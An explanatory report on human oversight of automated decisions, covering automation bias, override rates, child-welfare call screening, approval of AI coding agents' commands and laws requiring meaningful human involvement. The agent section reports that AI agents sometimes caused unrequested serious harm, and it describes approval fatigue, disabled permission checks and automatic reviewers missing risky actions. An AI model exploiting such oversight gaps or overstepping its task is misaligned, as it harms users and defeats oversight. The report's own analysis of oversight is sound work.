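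HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants in a University of Washington experiment mirrored the bias in AI suggestions when choosing which job candidates to interview. They chose three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified and had names and affiliations that signalled their race. After one round without AI, participants saw simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

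This kind of error is hard to catch one file at a time. When four equally good candidates compete for three interviews, a recruiter can defend leaving out any one of them. The discrimination appears only in the pattern across many choices, which a reviewer who sees single cases cannot check. The mistake with the cleaner's pay slips is easier to catch because the proof is in her file.

### What Poland's override rate leaves out

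*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that Polish caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the categories that software recommended for job seekers. Their working conditions resembled the rent reviewer's. A hidden formula turned the answers to 24 questions into points, and caseworkers had to justify a decision only if it differed from the software's.

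A good reviewer rarely overrules a system that is rarely wrong, so the caseworkers could have accepted 96% of recommendations without rubber-stamping them. A flawless reviewer at the rent office would overrule 5% of recommendations, or only 1% if the software improved to one mistake in every 100 cases.

It is unclear what the right override rate in Poland would have been. The labour ministry tuned the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into the middle category and the rest would split equally between the other two. It did not separately estimate each person's needs or chances of finding work, so there was nothing to compare the software's categories with.

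Caseworkers could also change the result without recording an override. They entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves, and some used those answers to influence the category. Jędrzej Niklas describes three approaches in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for the Berlin research institute HIIG. Many caseworkers treated the computer's decision as final, some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to suit the unemployed person's expectations. Caseworkers who adjusted the answers might never override the software, yet they could influence the outcome more than colleagues who occasionally overrode it.

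A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. In the rent office, the reviewer in the table's third row overrules the software more often than the one in the second row but leaves more errors. The American judges who overruled recommendations to release defendants were not rubber-stamping, but Green considered most of their departures from the tools' advice harmful.

Researchers can tell whether reviewers are catching mistakes only if they know which outputs were wrong. A software fault in Pennsylvania gave them a rare chance to check.

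### Why Allegheny's call screeners overrode wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored calls from 1 to 20. The staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which sends a social worker to investigate the family. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another call, and displays the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can screen it out only with a supervisor's approval.

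For a time, a glitch fed the tool zeros in place of some of the families' real data. The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with those the tool should have displayed. They analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool arrived, and left out calls on which staff had no choice.

The staff took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. They screened in 71% of the calls that should have had the mandatory label under the correct calculation, up from 58% before the tool.

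Screeners overrode the tool's "mandatory" label about a third of the time, even though this required a supervisor's approval. They screened in 66% of the calls with that label, but only 57% when the label was a mistake.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, as the county offered services to more than half of the screened-in families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff screened in calls that should have had the mandatory label about as often even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

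The study has several limits. It counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from the tool's correct calculation, but even the correct calculation might have been wrong about the child. Most displayed scores were right or close to it. Except among the highest scores, staff were not clearly better at rejecting scores that were too high. The 57% is not a failure rate, because something the caller said could justify an investigation even when the label was a mistake.

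Staff may not have realised that any particular score was faulty, but they could form their own view of a family and follow it when it conflicted with the score. This protected many families from bad scores, but it could not repair the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have discovered the glitch if the screen had shown the tool's inputs. But staff might also have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records.

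De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result partly to the information available to staff, who had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's system. That system held the correct data even when the tool was using zeros. Staff also had time to inspect those records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county told them that the score did not dictate the decision. The study looked back at real decisions, so it cannot show how much each of these conditions contributed.

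Needing a supervisor's approval made it harder for Allegheny's staff to disagree, just as having to write a justification did in Poland. The staff still disagreed in a third of mandatory cases, so such an obstacle does not always stop people who have good evidence of their own. The rent reviewer also has good evidence, in the cleaner's file, but only 52 seconds to read it.

### Permission requests from AI agents

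Programmers who use AI agents now do similar review work. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to ask its user for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gave a figure of 97%.

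These figures have the same weakness as Poland's override rate. Most commands are harmless, so even a very attentive user would approve most requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's agent Codex, of which 720 reached outside its protected workspace and would have needed a person's permission. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 instead and approved 713, or 99%. That reviewer missed about 10% of unauthorised, risky actions in a separate test, but it shows that a reviewer can examine every request and still approve nearly all of them.

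A better test is to plant a request that the user should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a practice environment where, partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The hypothetical rent reviewer, who spots 30% of errors and acts on half of them, corrects 15%.

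Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these results while making the automatic reviewer, called auto mode, the default for many customers, so it had a reason to show that manual approval works badly. The testers had none of their own files at risk and might have looked harder if they had. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but testers who reached 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

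Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than that from the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, a much higher rate than for commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Many of these rejections may reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it does suggest that people who approve nearly every command are still willing to say no.

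Many users reduce the number of approval requests they receive. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule allows almost any action, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

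People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions individually and still oversee it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

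Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). Some of their interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of interruptions that Anthropic had its own AI classify, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow or excessive.

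Users get even fewer approval requests in auto mode. If the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. The user might then have to judge a risky command in the middle of work they have not been following.

### Whether reviewing wears down the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, mainly argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in.

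The paper describes shortcuts that experienced programmers take with AI agents. Some assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code that passes its tests is correct. These assumptions save time and are often right. But a programmer who relies on them reviews the agent's account of its work instead of the work itself, and gets less practice at finding faults.

Careless approvals could also affect the agent, because developers often train AI systems on user feedback. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful. The paper presents this feedback loop as a risk and does not show that it has happened.

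One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the work is in progress. It adds that agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. The distinction is reasonable, but much of the paper's evidence of lost skill comes from programmers' own reports or from other tasks, such as writing essays with AI.

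Spatola reports that people relied more over time on AI systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the AI later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

Anthropic's figures are inconclusive. A refusal rate that falls during one session could recover after a night's sleep. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some people get better at knowing when to step in, but users who found it hard to supervise may have given up before they became experienced.

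Allegheny's call screeners had learned their job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who joined later would do as well. The county could test this by giving both groups the same past cases, some with deliberately wrong scores. If the newer staff overrode fewer of the wrong scores despite having the same records and time, that would be good evidence that learning the job with the tool had weakened their ability to check it.

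## What laws on human involvement require of the person

Some laws on automated decisions exempt a company from a duty if a person takes part in the decision. Others require a person with particular skills and powers, and two new American laws also require corroboration of the machine's output or proof that the person judged independently.

A hypothetical dismissal shows how much these differences matter. A warehouse uses software to score its pickers, the workers who fetch goods for orders. One picker's handheld scanner failed for two shifts, so the picker worked from paper lists. The software recorded no scans for those shifts, gave the picker a score of 31 out of 100 and recommended dismissal. The manager read the score and the recommendation and signed within a minute. The log shows two blank shifts, but the repair ticket that explains them is in a different system.

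### Duties that disappear when a person is added

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

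These duties do not apply if a human makes the decision with the software's help. A company that wants to avoid them therefore has a reason to add a person, and the cheapest person who satisfies the law is one who signs quickly. SmarterArticles' blog essay *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes researcher Ben Wagner's 2019 definition of "quasi-automation" as systems that include humans as a "rubber-stamping mechanism". Wagner warned that rules written for purely automated decisions would not cover these systems.

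The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's profiles without influencing the result does not count. The guidelines are not binding law, but under them a decision is "solely" automated unless the person involved has much of what this report calls authority.

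The EU's highest court narrowed the gap in another way in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The agency therefore keeps its duties even when the refusal comes from a bank clerk who follows the score. If an outside company had calculated the picker's score, the picker could try to use this reasoning against that company.

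The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption for text. Under Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Act sets no standard for this review. An editor who checks every claim in an article and one who only skims it for spelling mistakes could both remove the label. A publisher that expects the label to put readers off has a reason to choose the quick skim. Someone must take editorial responsibility for the article, which limits the harm, but this requirement doesn't govern how carefully the editor reviews it.

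California's new privacy rules use the same structure with a stricter test. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must understand the output and how to use it, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules take effect on January 1, 2027, and apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

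A business covered by the rules must give notice before using the tool, and must usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It can avoid these duties by having a person with real authority make the decision. Merely adding a signature does not exempt it, provided somebody checks. The warehouse manager looked at no other information, so the picker's dismissal would count as automated.

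### The Uber drivers' case in Amsterdam

The best-known test of nominal human involvement under the GDPR began in 2020. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud, some for irregular trips and others for using software to manipulate its app, and had closed their accounts. Four drivers from Britain and Portugal took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. A British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported them.

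The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached these decisions. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. The drivers' right to an explanation therefore depended on whether a human had been involved.

Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist risk team then investigated, and that at least two employees had to agree before it closed a driver's account. As described, this was a strong safeguard, since neither the software nor a single careless employee could dismiss a driver alone. In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's description and found that humans had made the decisions.

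The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on April 4, 2023. It found that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. They worked at an office in Kraków, Poland, and the drivers had no chance to speak to them before losing their accounts. The drivers received standard messages that did not explain what each driver had done.

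These findings concern skill and information, which are two parts of authority. A reviewer who cannot hear the driver's explanation can judge a suspicious trip only from the software's output. Agreement between two such reviewers adds little, because both rely on the same output. The court did not need to decide whether the employees had enough time, or whether Uber would have supported an employee who disagreed with the software.

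The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions, including the factors behind them, and did not accept that trade secrets justified withholding this information from drivers. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given an adequate explanation and put the accumulated penalties at €584,000.

The ruling depended on what Uber could show about its reviewers. Another company with the same two-person rule might win if it kept training records and notes of each investigation. That result is sensible if the notes describe real work, but a court may find it hard to tell whether a reviewer was careful or only well documented. The drivers needed two and a half years and outside support to get this far, and they won mainly information.

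The warehouse manager's signature would probably not count as human involvement under the court's reasoning. The manager may know the job far better than Uber's team in Kraków knew the drivers, but did not use that knowledge, and nobody asked the picker about the blank shifts.

### Laws that describe the person

The AI Act also regulates human oversight directly, for a list of "high-risk" uses that includes software for monitoring workers or deciding whom to dismiss. Article 14 is addressed to the companies that build such systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

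- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

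Together the two articles cover most of the four parts of authority, dealing in some detail with information, skill and the power to intervene. Neither covers how long an overseer should have for each case. The only possible reference to protecting someone who overrules the system is the word "support", which could mean anything from a technical helpline to a promise of no reprisals.

The final Act also kept the draft's two-person rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Uber's two employees would not automatically have met such a standard, since they would also have needed that competence, training and authority.

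The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, gives December 2027 as the date by which most global companies must comply. McClune argues that nobody has said exactly how to provide this oversight or enforce it, and that companies tend to penalise the person who overrides a system. The complaint about enforcement is too strong, because a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act does not specify what counts as adequate competence or support in a given workplace.

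Until then, Articles 14 and 26 do not help the picker. Even afterwards, a one-minute signature alone would not break them, because the Act does not require a human to consider every dismissal. The warehouse could assign oversight to someone else, who watches scores across the site and steps in when they look wrong. If it had trained the manager and given them the right to refuse a recommendation, it could argue that it had complied even though the manager looked no further. But the picker would have a right under Article 86 to a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

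Britain has taken a middle course by setting a standard for the person's involvement but leaving it largely undefined. Since February 5, 2026, Article 22A of its version of the GDPR has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful.

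If the involvement was not meaningful, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and to let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Britain used to prohibit significant automated decisions except in three situations, much as the EU still does. It now generally allows them with these safeguards, though stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive information such as health data.

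This change weakens people's protection against automated decisions, but it also gives companies less reason to pretend that a person made them. Under the EU rule, the warehouse may have no lawful basis for an automated dismissal, so it needs the manager's signature to count as human involvement. Under the British rule, it can admit that the software decided, inform the picker and offer a review. If the picker asks for one and a competent person finds the repair ticket, the openly automated process will have served the picker better than a nominal human decision with no appeal.

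Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the law read more strictly. It concluded in its September 2026 report, quoted in Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), that a human reviewer's "mere presence" does not make their involvement meaningful. The committee argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

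The committee's conclusion is a recommendation to the government, which has not adopted it as law. The manager's minute would still be hard to defend as meaningful involvement under the existing wording, since the manager saw only the software's result.

### California's duty to corroborate

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

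This gives the reviewer a veto over the employer's use of the score, although the employer could still dismiss the worker on other grounds. But the Act sets no minimum time for the review and does not require the reviewer to have training, expertise or independence from the manager who wants to dismiss the worker.

The reviewer can corroborate the decision with personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews. The Act also allows the reviewer to use the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system), which could defeat the purpose of corroboration. The picker's score came from the shift log, which shows two shifts without a single scan. A manager who checked the score against the log would find that they matched, because both came from the same broken scanner.

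The manager signed after reading only the score and so corroborated nothing, which means the warehouse would be in breach. Spending a second minute on the log might be enough to comply. A judge could decide that corroboration requires evidence from another source, but the wording makes that hard to argue.

An earlier version of the bill would have helped the picker more. According to an analysis that the California Legislature published in June 2026, that version required an independent investigation, which the final Act does not. It also gave workers the right to a copy of the last 12 months of their data. Under the final Act, they can request only a "meaningful, objective description" of the data. The picker might learn from a description only that the system used scan rates, while a copy would have shown two blank shifts on dates when the scanner was broken.

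The employer also makes the initial decision about whether it relied primarily on the system. The Act does not define "primarily", and an employer that did not rely primarily on the system owes neither corroboration nor notice. Like Article 22, this gives employers an incentive to overstate the human's role to try to avoid the duty. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the bill as requiring oversight whenever employers use such systems to "assist" in these decisions, which is broader than the enacted text.

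The Act counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. However, the clause that shifts the burden refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the Act refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" seems to be left over from earlier versions that covered it. An employer's lawyer could argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal case, though the sentence containing that clause also mentions termination decisions.

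The penalty is $500 for each violation. If a manager's time costs $60 an hour, a one-minute signature costs $1 and an hour's investigation costs $60. The warehouse saves $59 by cutting the investigation short, so on these figures the penalty outweighs the saving only if the warehouse has more than about a 12% chance of having to pay it. A lawsuit could cost much more, because the state can also seek an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. But workers cannot sue under the Act themselves, according to law professor Robin Feldman, quoted by SmarterArticles, so the picker would have to persuade the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to take the case.

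Unions strongly supported the bill, which the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, described its aim as "That bosses should have souls". The Act also gives unions something to bargain with, since a collective agreement can waive the Act's protections only if the waiver is explicit and the agreement provides its own protection from management by algorithm.

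Their concern goes back at least to a case at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told federal labour officials that its system generated warnings and terminations automatically, "without input from supervisors". About 300 full-time workers at the site, which employed around 2,500 people, lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. SB 947 would require somebody to corroborate the system's output before Amazon could use it, so the possibility of an override would not be enough.

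Employers objected to the cost and complexity. The law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) warned of significant new obligations on top of existing regulations. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill through a coalition, according to its *Bill Tracker*. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, told the Guardian that having "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" did not reflect reality. Newsom had shared some of these concerns in 2025, when he vetoed an earlier bill partly because it would have required notices about "even the most innocuous tools". SB 947 dropped the vetoed bill's advance notice requirement, so workers learn about the system only after it has contributed to a decision against them.

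### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's law covers a wider range of decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, if an automated output "materially influences" them, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law seems to cover the picker's dismissal, because its definition of a consumer includes employees and an "adverse outcome" includes a decision that ends someone's access to an opportunity.

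Like the GDPR, the Colorado law gives companies a reason to say that a human decided. If the system's output did not materially influence the decision, the company does not have to provide notice or a review. But rules that the state's Attorney General adopted on November 19, 2026, put the burden of proving this on the company. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes Rule 6.2, under which a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the company reviewed it before or while deciding.

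The company can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the rules list several kinds:

- the person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- the person had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- the person had the authority to carry out their own review
- the person had expertise in the subject
- the company made a decision that was not consistent with the output

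One example in the rules describes a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies even here, but evidence of the manager's review can probably rebut it. The company has no rebuttal if the manager hires whoever the software ranked first without checking anything else.

The list covers three of the four parts of authority, and it is the only one of these legal tests to mention time explicitly. The last item is the weakest, because an override does not prove that someone judged well. A company could build a record by overruling its software in a few low-stakes cases. The other items can also become mere paperwork. A computer log may record that a file was open for 40 minutes, but not whether the manager was reading it.

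For the picker, the presumption would hold, because the manager looked only at the score and spent a minute on the decision. If the manager had opened the shift log, asked the picker about the blank shifts and found the repair ticket, the warehouse could have rebutted the presumption with a short note of these steps. The manager would then probably not have dismissed the picker.

The presumption covers outputs that the company reviews "before or during" the decision, so a manager who reached a view first and looked at the score afterwards would apparently not trigger it, as long as the view did not change. Research on anchoring also supports seeing the evidence before the score. Companies could also avoid the presumption by replacing scores with written summaries, since the law generally excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review. This would be less useful,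 because a summary that leaves out the broken scanner could mislead a manager as badly as a score.

The presumption means that the law covers the software and that the picker has certain rights. It does not make the warehouse liable for a wrong decision. The warehouse must explain the software's role within 30 days, and the picker can then ask for a "meaningful human review". Under the statute, the reviewer must have training, enough information to understand the output and its limitations, and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Staney reports that the warehouse must finish this review within 45 days of the request, and that AI may not assist in it.

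This definition comes closest, of the clauses discussed here, to describing a real overseer, though it does not mention time or protection. A company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is a large exception. The review also comes late. If the warehouse used the full 30 days, the picker could wait 75 days for an answer even after asking for a review at once.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming it would need two-fifths of an additional full-time employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, but the budget does not suggest frequent inspections. A court order has also paused enforcement while Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenges the law, and the order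 lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

Business groups consider the presumption too broad. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that Colorado should narrow the presumption to the standard in the statute and give companies at least 12 months to comply after publishing the final rules. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold is far lower than the one in California's privacy rules, which cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations pressed for stronger rules.

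The Attorney General had considered two versions of the test. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, explained in August that both included a presumption that companies could rebut, and that they differed mainly in how much evidence a company would need to do so. The businesses are right that a presumption applying whenever a manager glances at the score will cover some decisions the score did not affect, but only the company can know what its manager looked at. The Uber drivers could not have proved what happened in Kraków, and the picker cannot prove that the manager took one minute.

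### Presence, authority or proof

The table shows what each law requires of the person and what that would mean for the one-minute dismissal if the law were in force where the warehouse is.

| Law | What it demands | The one-minute dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Presence by its wording, authority as regulators and the Amsterdam court read it | Probably automated, and perhaps unlawful |
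| AI Act, Article 50 (labels on text) | Presence, with someone responsible for publication | Not covered |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Authority for whoever oversees the system | Not a breach in itself |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A and 22C | "Meaningful" involvement, or safeguards instead | Probably automated, so the picker can contest it |
| California privacy rules | Authority, or notice and other rights instead | Automated, so the picker has those rights |
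| California SB 947 | Corroboration by any human | A breach, but one more minute might cure it |
| Colorado SB 26-189 and Rule 6.2 | Proof of authority, or notice and a review instead | Presumption stands, so the picker can ask for a review |

Of all the parts of a reviewer's authority, these laws most neglect protection from retaliation. If the manager had refused to sign and missed a target for removing slow workers, most of the laws would not have protected the manager. SB 947 might, because it forbids retaliation against any employee who helps "in any manner" to enforce it, and a manager who declines to corroborate a bad score could claim to have helped. But the clause seems to have been written for the workers under review, and no court has yet decided whether it also covers their reviewer.

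## What a person without power is good for and what harm the role does

An attendant who cannot stop a train does nothing to catch the machine's mistakes, and neither does a manager who signs whatever the software recommends. People in these positions may still do some good, but they can also lend credibility to a bad system and may end up taking the blame for it.

### Getting people to use a safe machine

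People stay away from machines they distrust, and the alternative may be more dangerous. Suppose a mountain road causes ten serious injuries per ten million trips, and an automatic cable car causes one. The presence of an attendant with no controls persuades people to make two million trips a year by cable car instead of by road. Those trips would cause 2 serious injuries a year by road but 0.2 by cable car, so the attendant prevents 1.8 a year. Once riders are used to the cable car, the company can withdraw the attendant, as Delhi's metro did.

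However, the attendant would be just as persuasive in a dangerous cabin, so riders cannot tell from the attendant whether theirs is safe. If the cable car really caused 20 injuries per ten million trips, the same two million trips would cause four injuries instead of two. This defence therefore depends on separate evidence that the machine is safe, and a company without that evidence has the greatest need for an attendant to reassure riders.

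### Help, security and company

Attendants also do useful things that don't involve controlling the machine. New York's lobby attendants challenged strangers and helped elderly tenants, and its subway attendants could call the police. A nervous passenger may just want someone to talk to.

Helping riders is a reason to have staff, but not to keep them beside the machine. A helper might do the most good at the station entrance or during the last hour of the evening service. Leaving the helper in the operator's old place also encourages riders to think that the helper still runs the machine. The objection to keeping a helper there is weaker for a long tunnel or a high cable, where only someone already aboard can help at once.

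### A trained person for rare failures

Even a reliable train can stop in a tunnel, and passengers then need someone who can restart it or lead them out. An attendant could be valuable in that situation even if they normally play no part in running the train.

People are bad at noticing failures in machines that seldom fail. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research for *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and concluded that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Operators are more likely to stop watching closely when a machine works well, a tendency researchers call automation complacency.

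People in this role can also lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years only reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

These objections are strong when someone has to notice a silent fault within seconds, but weaker when the train has already stopped and everyone knows it. Regular drills can keep evacuation skills fresh, though they do little to keep someone attentive on an uneventful trip.

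### Being heard by a person

The cleaner whose rent support the city refused may want to tell someone about her corrected pay slip, even if that person cannot reverse the refusal. Psychologists have studied this wish since the 1970s as part of *procedural justice*, people's sense that an authority reached its decision fairly. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews a large body of research showing that people care a great deal about the process, even when the outcome goes against them. Researchers have found this in many countries and in settings including lawsuits, policing and taxation.

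Researchers disagree about why people value a chance to speak. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began this research, argued that people value it because they expect it to bring a better outcome. If so, a powerless listener is worth nothing once the speaker learns that the result cannot change. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind emphasised that the way an authority treats people also shows them whether it respects them. On this view, listening has a value of its own. Some experiments support this, finding that a chance to speak can improve people's reactions even when it has obviously not changed the outcome.

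MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". The danger is that if a hearing satisfies people whatever its result, an organisation can offer hearings instead of correct decisions. The cleaner might go home calmer, decide not to appeal, and lose money she was owed.

According to Bies's *Beyond 'Voice'*, whether people think a procedure is fair also depends partly on the decision-maker's justification and sincerity. It would be respectful and useful for a reviewer to tell the cleaner, "I can't change this, but I can explain it and show you how to appeal." Pretending to reconsider would be disrespectful, even if she never found out.

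### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators concluded from other readings that there was too much water. They shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the operators had the power to act without the information to act well, and managers had ignored the faulty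 filters that started the trouble.

Technical rules can also direct blame towards the operator. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard, its autopilot had met its certification standard. An autopilot meets that standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under the rules, any failure after the handover is the pilot's, even if years of automated flying have weakened the pilot's skills.

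Elish accepts that somebody has to answer for an accident and that a machine cannot. But the operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. The technicians could not know about the fault unless patients reported pain, and nearly two years passed before the accidents became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seemed able to do something.

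### The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to monitor the car, was sitting behind the wheel with a brake pedal at her feet.

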